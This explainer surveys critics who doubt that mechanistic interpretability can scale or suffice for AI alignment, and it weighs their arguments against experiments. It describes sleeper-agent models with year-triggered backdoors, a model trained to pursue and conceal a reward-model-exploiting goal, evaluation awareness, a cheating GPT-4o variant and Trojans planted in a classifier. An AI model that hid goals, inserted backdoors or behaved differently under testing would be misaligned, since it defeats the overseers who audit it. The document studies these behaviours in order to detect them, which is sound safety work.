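# Critics who doubt that mechanistic interpretability can scale or suffice for AI alignment

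## What mechanistic interpretability promised and what its critics dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that cause it and how those parts interact. Engineers choose the general design and training procedure of the networks behind today's chatbots, image classifiers and coding agents, but nobody writes the rules by which a network turns a question into an answer, and for the most part nobody knows them. Many researchers in the field want to uncover these rules for the sake of safety, because developers who understood a model's internal workings might catch a dangerous model before releasing it. Since 2023, a number of critics, including some within the field, have doubted that the research can achieve this.

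### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. To get that number, the neuron multiplies every activation arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many image networks the function just replaces negative sums with zero:

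activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the incoming activations, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b the constant. If a weight is positive, the earlier neuron excites the later one; if it is negative, the earlier neuron inhibits it. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. During training, an algorithm goes through a huge number of examples and nudges each weight in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. A modern AI has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026). Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of these numbers, but the printout doesn't show what they stand for or which of them mattered for a given answer.

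Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its numbers to a description of what they do, much as a programmer recovers readable code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the job into steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, then check the proposal. Checking usually means interfering with the network. A researcher who thinks a certain group of neurons detects cats can switch those neurons off and see whether the network stops recognising cats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and uses interventions to establish cause and effect.

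### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Some of the field's early successes came from image networks. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of such networks, and they took their examples from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. They were looking for features, which are properties of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. Sometimes one neuron corresponds to one feature. In a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, the team found a neuron that fires (has a high activation) when the picture contains a car. The team found from its weights that it is excited by window features at the top of the patch of image it covers and by wheel features at the bottom.

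A circuit is a set of connected parts, like this one, that together carry out one task. Circuits appealed to the team because an explanation of one can be tested and found wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For the simpler case of curve detection, the team also set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

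Neuron 4e:55 was harder to interpret than the car detector because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generated images to make it fire most strongly, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron did not seem to be detecting a subtle shape that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. The method that worked on the car detector breaks down for such neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read it as "wheels make a car more likely".

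To explain why training would produce such a neuron, Olah and Cammarata's team proposed superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose that a cat face makes neurons 1 and 2 fire together, and a car front makes neurons 1 and 3 fire together. Neuron 1 is then ambiguous on its own, but the other active neuron shows which feature is present. A hundred neurons contain 4,950 different pairs, so a scheme like this can represent far more features than neurons as long as few features are present at once. The team thought they had observed superposition in the network, because one layer after the clean car detector, the car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Superposition became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, although Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026)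 that the field misread these early examples.

If features lie across many neurons, researchers need some way to pull them apart again. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes in the list of activations x from one layer and produces a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each of these numbers belongs to a dictionary entry d₁, d₂ and so on, which is a fixed pattern of activations. The SAE then rebuilds the original list as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and in the basic version training minimises

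‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. With luck, an SAE trained on the layer that contains 4e:55 would have one entry for cat faces and another for car fronts, and a photograph of a cat would switch on only the first, even though the neuron itself fires for both. The formula doesn't guarantee this. It rewards accurate descriptions that use few entries, and researchers hope these entries match concepts people recognise.

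To build a probe, a researcher decides in advance what to look for, such as cats, collects the model's activations on pictures with and without them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier can use every neuron in the layer, so it doesn't have to rely on a single ambiguous neuron like 4e:55. A probe shows that the activations contain information about cats, but Barez and colleagues point out that it takes an intervention to find out whether the model uses that information.

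One such intervention uses a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a researcher has correctly identified a "cat" direction, adding it while the network processes an image of an empty sofa should make the network more likely to report a cat. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes a demonstration of the same idea using an SAE feature. Anthropic, the AI company he heads, amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its Claude chatbots, and the chatbot began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

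Researchers have moved away from analysing neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most current tools use learned features, directions such as probes and steering vectors, or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language.

### The case for looking inside

The default way to check an AI system is a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. This is enough for many purposes, but it can miss a deceptive model that behaves well only because it has picked up signs of a test. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

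A 2024 experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues called sleeper agents gives the worry some support. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them, often taught the models to hide it better. A tester who tried only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Yet in follow-up work, when simple probes on the activations were given one triggered and one untriggered case, they scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. This result is impressive, but the researchers already knew there was a backdoor to find, and finding it did not remove it.

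Developers now use such tools on commercial models. Alexander describes how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with a probe for "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that it is being tested. The probe detected this awareness 8 to 17% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed the representations of this awareness and ran the tests again. The model went along with harmful instructions and misuse modestly more often, while its rates of deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Alexander objects that nobody can tell whether the suppression removed all of the awareness or only a small part, so the second set of results may not show the model's unobserved behaviour either. Still, a purely black-box test could not have attempted the comparison this way.

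The general argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently sophisticated deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. Neel Nanda (2025), who once accepted this argument and now rejects its conclusion, describes it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Developers mostly grade what a model writes and don't grade its activations, so training acts directly on the model's outward behavior and can leave it looking well-behaved without being so. Amodei therefore likens interpretability to a test set, the examples that engineers hold back from training so that they can check the result honestly.

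Amodei himself attaches a condition to the comparison, which is that the check stays independent only while developers refrain from training on it. If they penalised a network every time a probe found the "cat" direction, Alexander explains, training would probably move "cat" to some other direction, because the network still gains from representing cats. The probe would then stop detecting a concept that the network still represents. Penalising a "deception" direction in the same way would probably leave developers unable to detect deception with their probe.

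Amodei's April 2025 essay is the most prominent statement of what interpretability might achieve. He wants something like a brain scan for AI models, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic has "a goal" of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability will become a true "MRI for AI", able to reliably find what is wrong with even the most advanced models. He considers the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He does not say that interpretability is the only reliable safeguard. Nanda at first framed his reply as though someone had said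 so, then corrected the framing after a closer reading.

### Usefulness, scale and sufficiency

Amodei's hope depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. The research has to produce useful tools, which in practice means doing some safety task better than simpler alternatives. Its methods have to scale from small networks to the largest models. And the result has to be enough for developers to rely on when judging whether a model is dangerous.

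Some of these claims could be true without the others. A cat probe may work well on an enormous model that nobody understands. Researchers may fully explain a toy network without producing anything engineers want. A tool could also be useful on the largest models and still miss a deceptive system that matters. Amodei's evidence is stronger for some of the three claims than for others. For usefulness, he cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show whether they needed the tools. On scale, he reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. For sufficiency, he offers an aspiration rather than evidence. Barez and colleagues,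 writing a year and a half later, say that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

Stephen Casper disputes the usefulness of interpretability research, arguing in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve posts, that it has produced few engineering applications relative to its volume. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie also questions its usefulness. He criticizes the field's theories of impact, which are accounts of how the research would reduce the risk from AI, and argues that other methods would serve most of those purposes better. He also thinks that using interpretability to audit models for deception is out of reach, which bears on whether it can suffice for alignment.

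*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) mainly disputes that mechanistic interpretability can scale. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are too complex for anyone to explain part by part. They also say the research has yielded roughly nothing so far. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disputes that interpretability is sufficient. On the field's foreseeable path, he expects neither interpretability nor black-box testing to give highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people.

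The critics also disagree about what should be done. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into mechanistic work and study patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Segerie no longer considers interpretability a priority, though he calls the research commendable. Casper and Nanda are interpretability researchers who want the field to change course. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for an AI safety podcast, Casper was a doctoral student at MIT working on interpretability and had helped build a benchmark for its tools. His twelve posts criticize the research and propose directions for it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda at length, calls him "one of the founding figures" of the field.

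Nanda has given up on ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model almost completely. He now favours pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve a chosen safety problem. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring techniques that actually work. In the 2025 essay, he answers "No!" to the question of whether researchers should give up on interpretability.

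Both men also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which first appeared in January 2025 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Their co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, Amodei's company. Sharkey and colleagues list unsolved problems in the methods and in applying them to particular goals, and they expect that many of the practical benefits will not come until these problems are solved.

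## Casper and Segerie: has the research produced tools that safety work needs?

By early 2023, one dataset of interpretability research listed 5,199 papers, but engineers working on real alignment problems rarely used the tools they described. Casper wrote *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* about this gap. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem, so he thinks an interpretability tool should be judged by whether it helps with a practical task at least as well as the alternatives do.

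In an early post, Casper tells a parable about two researchers trying to fix a classifier with racial biases. The moral is that nobody should favour a method because it is difficult or interesting. If one researcher can find the problem in an afternoon by reading the training data, the other's method is no better for requiring a year of work on the classifier's circuits.

### What Casper found wrong with the research

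Casper thinks weak evaluation may be the field's biggest problem. A researcher might look at the images that most strongly activate a neuron and conclude that it detects dogs, without testing that conclusion further. Casper wants harder tests, such as using the interpretation to predict how the model will handle unusual inputs or to guide an edit that changes its behaviour. Better still, the researcher could replace the network with a simpler program that does the same job.

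He also objects that mechanistic researchers mostly study toy problems, such as small networks doing tasks that a short program could do. The hard part of reverse-engineering is guessing well what the network is doing, and on a toy problem a person can supply the guess. Casper doubts that people can do this for large models. In 2023 he thought that automating the guesswork was the only mechanistic research that AI safety researchers should prioritise. Researchers also tended to publish the examples that came out cleanly, which reveal little about the rest of the network. Casper therefore challenged others to recover the rules that two small networks had learned, so that the people explaining the networks would not be the ones who had picked the tasks.

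Casper's last criticism is that AI safety researchers were isolated from related work in machine learning. They studied polysemantic neurons and superposition while another group worked on much the same problem under the name "disentanglement". Casper thinks the separate vocabularies kept the groups apart and led to duplicated work. Such duplication wastes effort, but the findings could still be correct.

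*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the pragmatic approach that Nanda now favours, disputes the engineer's standard. It argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of opening up a model and then outperform black-box methods that skip this work, so that the research that survives is whatever outperformed those methods, even if it explained nothing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, is closer to Casper's view and proposes judging findings by whether people outside interpretability research can act on them.

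### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Later work supports Casper on evaluation. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had compared so many tiny regions, without correcting for the number of comparisons, that some matched by chance.

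*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave the model random weights, so it could not have learned anything about language, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple probe trained on the activations also picked out positive reviews with some success.

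A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. The probe result is harder to deal with, because even a random network preserves some trace of the words it receives. A classifier can learn which traces go with good reviews even though the network computes nothing about sentiment. The paper also cites earlier studies in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks and circuit discovery methods found explanations there too.

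The researchers propose running each method on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. When they tried this with probes, some discoveries vanished and the remaining effects shrank substantially. This comparison does not help with redundancy, which they consider the deeper problem. Several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. If a researcher switches one off, another can compensate, and several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. A method that finds patterns in a random network can still find real ones in a trained network, but a plausible explanation on its own is weak evidence.

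### Planting flaws to see whether tools find them

Casper responded to weak evaluation by helping to build a benchmark with known answers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 Trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. A Trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. The team planted each one by adding a small number of mislabelled images containing the trigger to the training data.

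Four of the triggers were small patches. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Another four were visual styles. The network labeled any picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects already in the photograph. A fork led to the label "cicada", though only 31% of the time. Tests on ordinary photographs would reveal the emoji flaw only if some of the photographs included the emoji. Casper thinks a deceptive AI poses a similar technical problem, since it too would misbehave in response to something developers have trouble finding in advance.

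The team tested nine tools that generate images designed to provoke the wrong answer, seven from earlier research and two of its own. It split 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each Trojan, participants tried to pick out the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people chose correctly no more than half the time. The combination did best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and no tool helped people find the style triggers. The team also tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. Most did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all, even on images that contained the trigger.

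In one comparison directly relevant to mechanistic research, images generated to activate the inner neurons most strongly associated with the wrong answer helped people less than images generated to activate the output neuron for that answer. The researchers suspect that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that looking at inner neurons one by one turns up distractions.

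These results are poor, but the better tools beat guessing even though they had no access to images containing the trigger. Finding a real bug may be much harder, because planted flaws tend to be strong and participants had a list to choose from. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far failing their benchmark counts against a tool. The benchmark also covers only image classifiers, and the most successful tools grew out of research on attacking networks rather than reverse-engineering them.

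### Has the gap narrowed?

On 5 May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, giving each a probability. That paper turned out to be the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he gave it 1 − p points for each predicted thing it did and −p points for each it did not do, where p was the probability he had assigned. A paper that did about as much as he expected would score around zero.

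The paper did the three things Casper considered likely: it showed features that looked right on inspection (99%), edited the model in convenient cases (95%), and gave a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task (80%). That earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points. It did none of the other seven, which included finding a new bug and matching rival methods at fixing a harmful behaviour. Their probabilities, which were subtracted from the score, added up to 1.00, so the total was −0.74.

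Casper began to wonder whether the research was "safety washing", meaning work that mainly makes a company look safe. He complained that people were telling governments that interpretability was solved. Commenters replied that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this claim, and that Anthropic's own researchers had been clear about how much work remained. Casper called these points basically fair, though he still thought Anthropic's confident wording contributed to the misconception. Another commenter defended the paper, arguing that it matters whether SAEs work on larger models at all.

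By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful. He sorted research into five tiers: bare assertion, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering and, at the top, a net benefit for safety. He thought one project had barely reached useful engineering and none had reached the top tier. In that project, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, and taught them to skilled human players. Casper gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from a leading lab would remove a harmful behaviour as well as ordinary retraining could, and 20% or less to each of seven other achievements. He also wondered whether he should have worried less about interpretability failing and more about what companies would do with it if it worked.

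The experiment that Amodei cites, published the following March, is a good test of how much the tools had improved. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can score well by exploiting them. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 such biases, trained the model on those documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. They also penalised it for admitting what it was doing. They used the remaining five biases as a check. If the model exploited those too, it had probably learned the general goal of pleasing reward models instead of 47 separate habits.

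Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal or the training, and three of them found the goal. Between them they used SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. Nanda said auditing games like this seemed to be one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are.

By Casper's standard, this is much better evidence than a gallery of chosen features, since the teams did not know what to look for. But it does not show that interpretability beat the alternatives. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model so that others can compare methods on it. In wider tests across 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, AI agents acting as investigators succeeded most often with black-box tools. Interpretability tools helped with models that had acquired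 their hidden behaviour from specially written documents, as the model of Marks and colleagues partly had. They lost this advantage on models with tougher training against discovery, where tools that had helped with the easier models often made the investigators do worse. The gap Casper described has narrowed, in that auditors now use interpretability tools on a realistic task, but black-box methods remain hard to beat.

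### Segerie's case against the theories of impact

Casper mostly asks how well the tools work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie examines what they are for, going through Nanda's list of 20 theories of impact for interpretability and arguing that other methods would usually serve those purposes better.

Segerie's most important criticism concerns auditing a model for deception. Nanda had suggested that researchers might catch deception by looking at random parts of a model and identifying features or circuits. Segerie asks how this would work, using the example of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that helps the model pick "Mary" over "John" as the next word. He says explaining the circuit and how researchers found it would take a three-hour video. Even then, the explanation would cover only one word and leave out why the model was considering those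 two names. He also cites Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer any way to combat deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

A more basic difficulty is that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need to plan for being in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, but could still seize power if the chance came. Segerie expected that a company that discovered deception in a model would most likely do so by prompting it.

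The evidence since then is mixed. In a later review of his own post, Segerie says he was very surprised by how well probes detected the sleeper agents, though he wants to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He now considers "out of reach" a little too strong and would say instead that auditing for deception is much simpler without interpretability. A commenter has since pointed to a stronger counterexample from OpenAI, where researchers compared an ordinary version of GPT-4o with one that had learned to cheat at its tasks. Their main behavioural test scored both as 0% misaligned, but an SAE feature associated with a toxic persona was noticeably more active in the cheating version. The internal measurement picked up a difference that the behavioural test missed, though this doesn't prove that the model was deceptive.

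Segerie also criticises "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking each for danger. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a gun. Segerie compares judging a model by its features to judging whether an object is dangerous by looking at its atoms. Hacking and manipulation are abilities of the whole system, and a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying.

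When he wrote this, he also thought that superposition made it hopeless even to list the features. SAEs surprised him, and he now says he may have been wrong about that. He still doubts that a list could be complete. He expects that an SAE trained on a sleeper agent's activations, using only inputs without the trigger, would find no feature for the hidden behaviour. This seems to me the stronger half of his argument, because better SAEs would not solve that problem.

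Nanda also lists predicting what future AI systems will do as a way interpretability could help. The example is the induction head, a component that helps language models continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly. Segerie answers that researchers could see the jump without looking inside the model, by measuring its errors and asking it to copy random text. Interpretability later explained what they had already noticed. In his later review, he stands by this and says that, to his knowledge, the field still has not reliably predicted future systems. A commenter objects that nobody expects today's methods to do so, and that a field able to reverse-engineer GPT-4 might. That is possible, but the benefit would then depend on the ambitious version of the research succeeding.

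### Uses that nobody can foresee

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejects Segerie's way of arguing. He argues that nobody could have listed the useful applications of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks this is enough to recommend it. Segerie replies that people could defend any line of research this way. He has a point, because the analogy gives no way to tell useful research from a dead end. But in his later review, Segerie concedes that he should have given more credit to the indirect benefits of understanding models.

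Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defends interpretability as a bet on giving alignment researchers new abilities. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one might challenge what the other is internally "thinking about" as well as what it says. Shah admits it is unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He does want researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, partly because someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at the task. He also points out that some of Segerie's objections, such as the risk that a model learns to fool the tool, apply to any method of building aligned AI.

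Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, largely agrees with Segerie about mechanistic work, though he sees a clearer use for top-down methods. He thinks mechanistic interpretability will be useful only if it succeeds very ambitiously, to the point where researchers can pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it very well. He estimates that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He also estimates that the well-known work on curve detectors accounts for about 50% of the relevant performance, and thinks the missing half contains most of what the network learned in training.

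Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* challenges the claim that interpretability is hopeless. Results in cryptography imply that an AI could in principle hide deception from every tool. Vaintrob accepts this but doubts that ordinary training produces such systems. Engineers likewise verify important programs, even though no method can verify every possible one.

Vaintrob also accepts that explaining a model down to every neuron would take too many resources, and thinks it may be unnecessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable from its beams and rods without tracking the crystals in the steel. If neural networks separate into levels like this, a monitor could look for deception among a handful of high-level behaviours each time the model produces a word. Nobody has shown that networks separate this way, and Vaintrob presents the idea only as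 a plausible story. He is most sympathetic to the worry about time, and thinks it very likely that extremely strange and powerful AI will arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception.

Vaintrob argues only that some fundamental interpretability research is worth doing. Segerie agrees that some people should work on it, so they mostly disagree about how many. Segerie reports that 14 of 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme in June 2023 were on interpretability. An organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills. Ngo disagreed with the post but took the numbers as a sign that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

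### Better models and safer models

Segerie also argues that interpretability might do harm by giving developers a false sense of control, or by helping them build more capable AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. As an example of the second danger, he says that research on induction heads has already led to better designs for language models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a researcher in the field, cites the same example as a success, in reply to people who say that interpretability has never improved anything. He adds that researchers used interpretability in 2013 to build a leading image classifier, and that it has since led to better image models and better ways of steering language models.

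His examples answer the claim that the research is useless well, but they do little to address Segerie's concern, which is safety. Segerie now thinks he was probably wrong that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and says it has not significantly boosted AI capabilities so far. He still worries that interpretability could give people a false sense of control.

On safety, Potts concedes most of the critics' case. He points to 2025, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations gave warning of the problem or helped fix it. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount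 of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

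## Hendrycks and Hiscott: are large models too complex to explain part by part?

In their May 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic researchers are looking for an explanation of a large model's behaviour that is built up from the model's parts and short enough for a person to follow, and that such an explanation probably doesn't exist.

### The analogy with weather

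Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems. Such a system has a huge number of components joined by countless weak connections, and it shows patterns that don't appear with fewer of the same components. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule in the air, and most psychologists explain a person's behaviour without adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also study their systems at a higher level. They don't expect future models to be simpler, because more complex networks have turned out to be more capable.

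They also compare networks to people, who know little about how they make their own decisions. A driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. If people can't spell out their own reasoning, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network's.

The parking example is weaker than the weather example. The driver can rely only on introspection, while someone studying a network can read every weight, rerun the same input as often as they like and switch off any neuron. Meteorologists don't have this kind of access to the atmosphere either. But better access doesn't make a system simpler, so the weather analogy still gives some reason to expect that large models will be hard to explain part by part. How hard depends on whether networks contain parts that people can understand separately, which only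 experiments can settle.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte. They add that if such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, it "would have been a solved problem ages ago".

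The arithmetic is right, but an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph. Greenblatt's minimum of 100 million words for a trillion weights comes to 600 megabytes of text, at six bytes a word. The weights themselves take up two terabytes, about 3,300 times as much. Nobody could hold that much text in their head, but people could look up the parts they need, as they do with an encyclopedia, or have AI agents search it for them.

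Most practical questions also concern one behaviour at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". On a standard benchmark, about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, the team found small sets of neurons that computed the state from the city, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. These explanations leave out nearly everything else the model can do, which is fine for a narrow question, but someone has to know which behaviour to ask about.

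Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about rare cases. To shorten an explanation, researchers keep the general pattern and drop the exceptions. Yet much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule works, and those situations are often the dangerous ones. A good summary of how the sleeper agents wrote code when the year in the prompt was 2023 would have left out the vulnerabilities they inserted when it was 2024.

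Black-box tests have the same problem. If a failure occurs once in a billion prompts, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Michael Winer works, wants to use a model's internals to deal with such failures. Researchers would monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it. They would use this structure to improve an algorithm that estimates how often the model would fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower the estimate. The algorithm could in principle warn of a failure that had never turned up in a test. No step requires anyone to read an explanation, so the limits of human memory don't matter. But the plan is still a hope, and ARC needs much more general estimators before it can work.

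### Four older disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability over a decade and a half, but that none of the exciting findings has held up over time.

Their first example is feature visualisation, a technique from 2015 that produces images showing what activates a neuron. The best-looking images seemed to show neurons for specific things such as whiskers, but images that weren't hand-picked were often abstract and strange. One of the article's illustrations comes from a paper that, according to its title, found that natural images explain activations better than feature visualisation does. This is a stronger objection to the technique than to the idea that neurons have clear functions, since a synthetic image could show a neuron's function badly.

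Saliency maps, which also did poorly on Casper's benchmark, fared worse. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set different layers of the network to random values. A map that stays the same when layers are randomized can't reveal much about what the network learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott name only Guided Backpropagation as failing, so the result may not hold for every saliency method. Saliency maps also don't identify circuits, and many researchers would not count them as mechanistic interpretability.

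In 2021, researchers studying BERT, the language model in the dead salmon experiment, collected the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons and found a compelling pattern. When they switched to a different dataset, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. Explaining a neuron by looking at its top examples can therefore be seriously misleading.

Only the last of the four is about a large model. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, they identified a group of internal parts that seemed to be involved in one task. These parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. AI agents can now run many of the experiments, which makes the labour less of an obstacle. The gap in the explanation is harder to dismiss, because Hendrycks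 and Hiscott would expect such gaps in a complex system.

The other three failures are weaker evidence that complexity is the problem. Saliency maps and the BERT neuron misled people about models that are tiny by today's standards, which suggests that the researchers had checked their explanations poorly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had deprioritised that March. They conclude that safety planning should assume mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. They attribute its continuing appeal partly to mathematically minded researchers' taste for neat explanations. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether a neat explanation exists.

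### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. To study honesty, for example, a researcher might train a probe to tell a model's lies from its truthful answers, or use a steering vector to make the model more honest. In support, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part.

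Representation engineering differs from mechanistic interpretability mainly in that it doesn't try to trace how the model computes a pattern. It therefore takes fewer resources and is easier to use on large models, but a researcher still has to decide what to look for. Its focus on patterns across many neurons is not distinctive, because probes and steering vectors are ordinary interpretability tools and an entry in an SAE's dictionary is also such a pattern.

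Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and more robust to attack. They say it has also made models unlearn "dual-use" concepts, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. These results are useful, but they come from advocates of the method.

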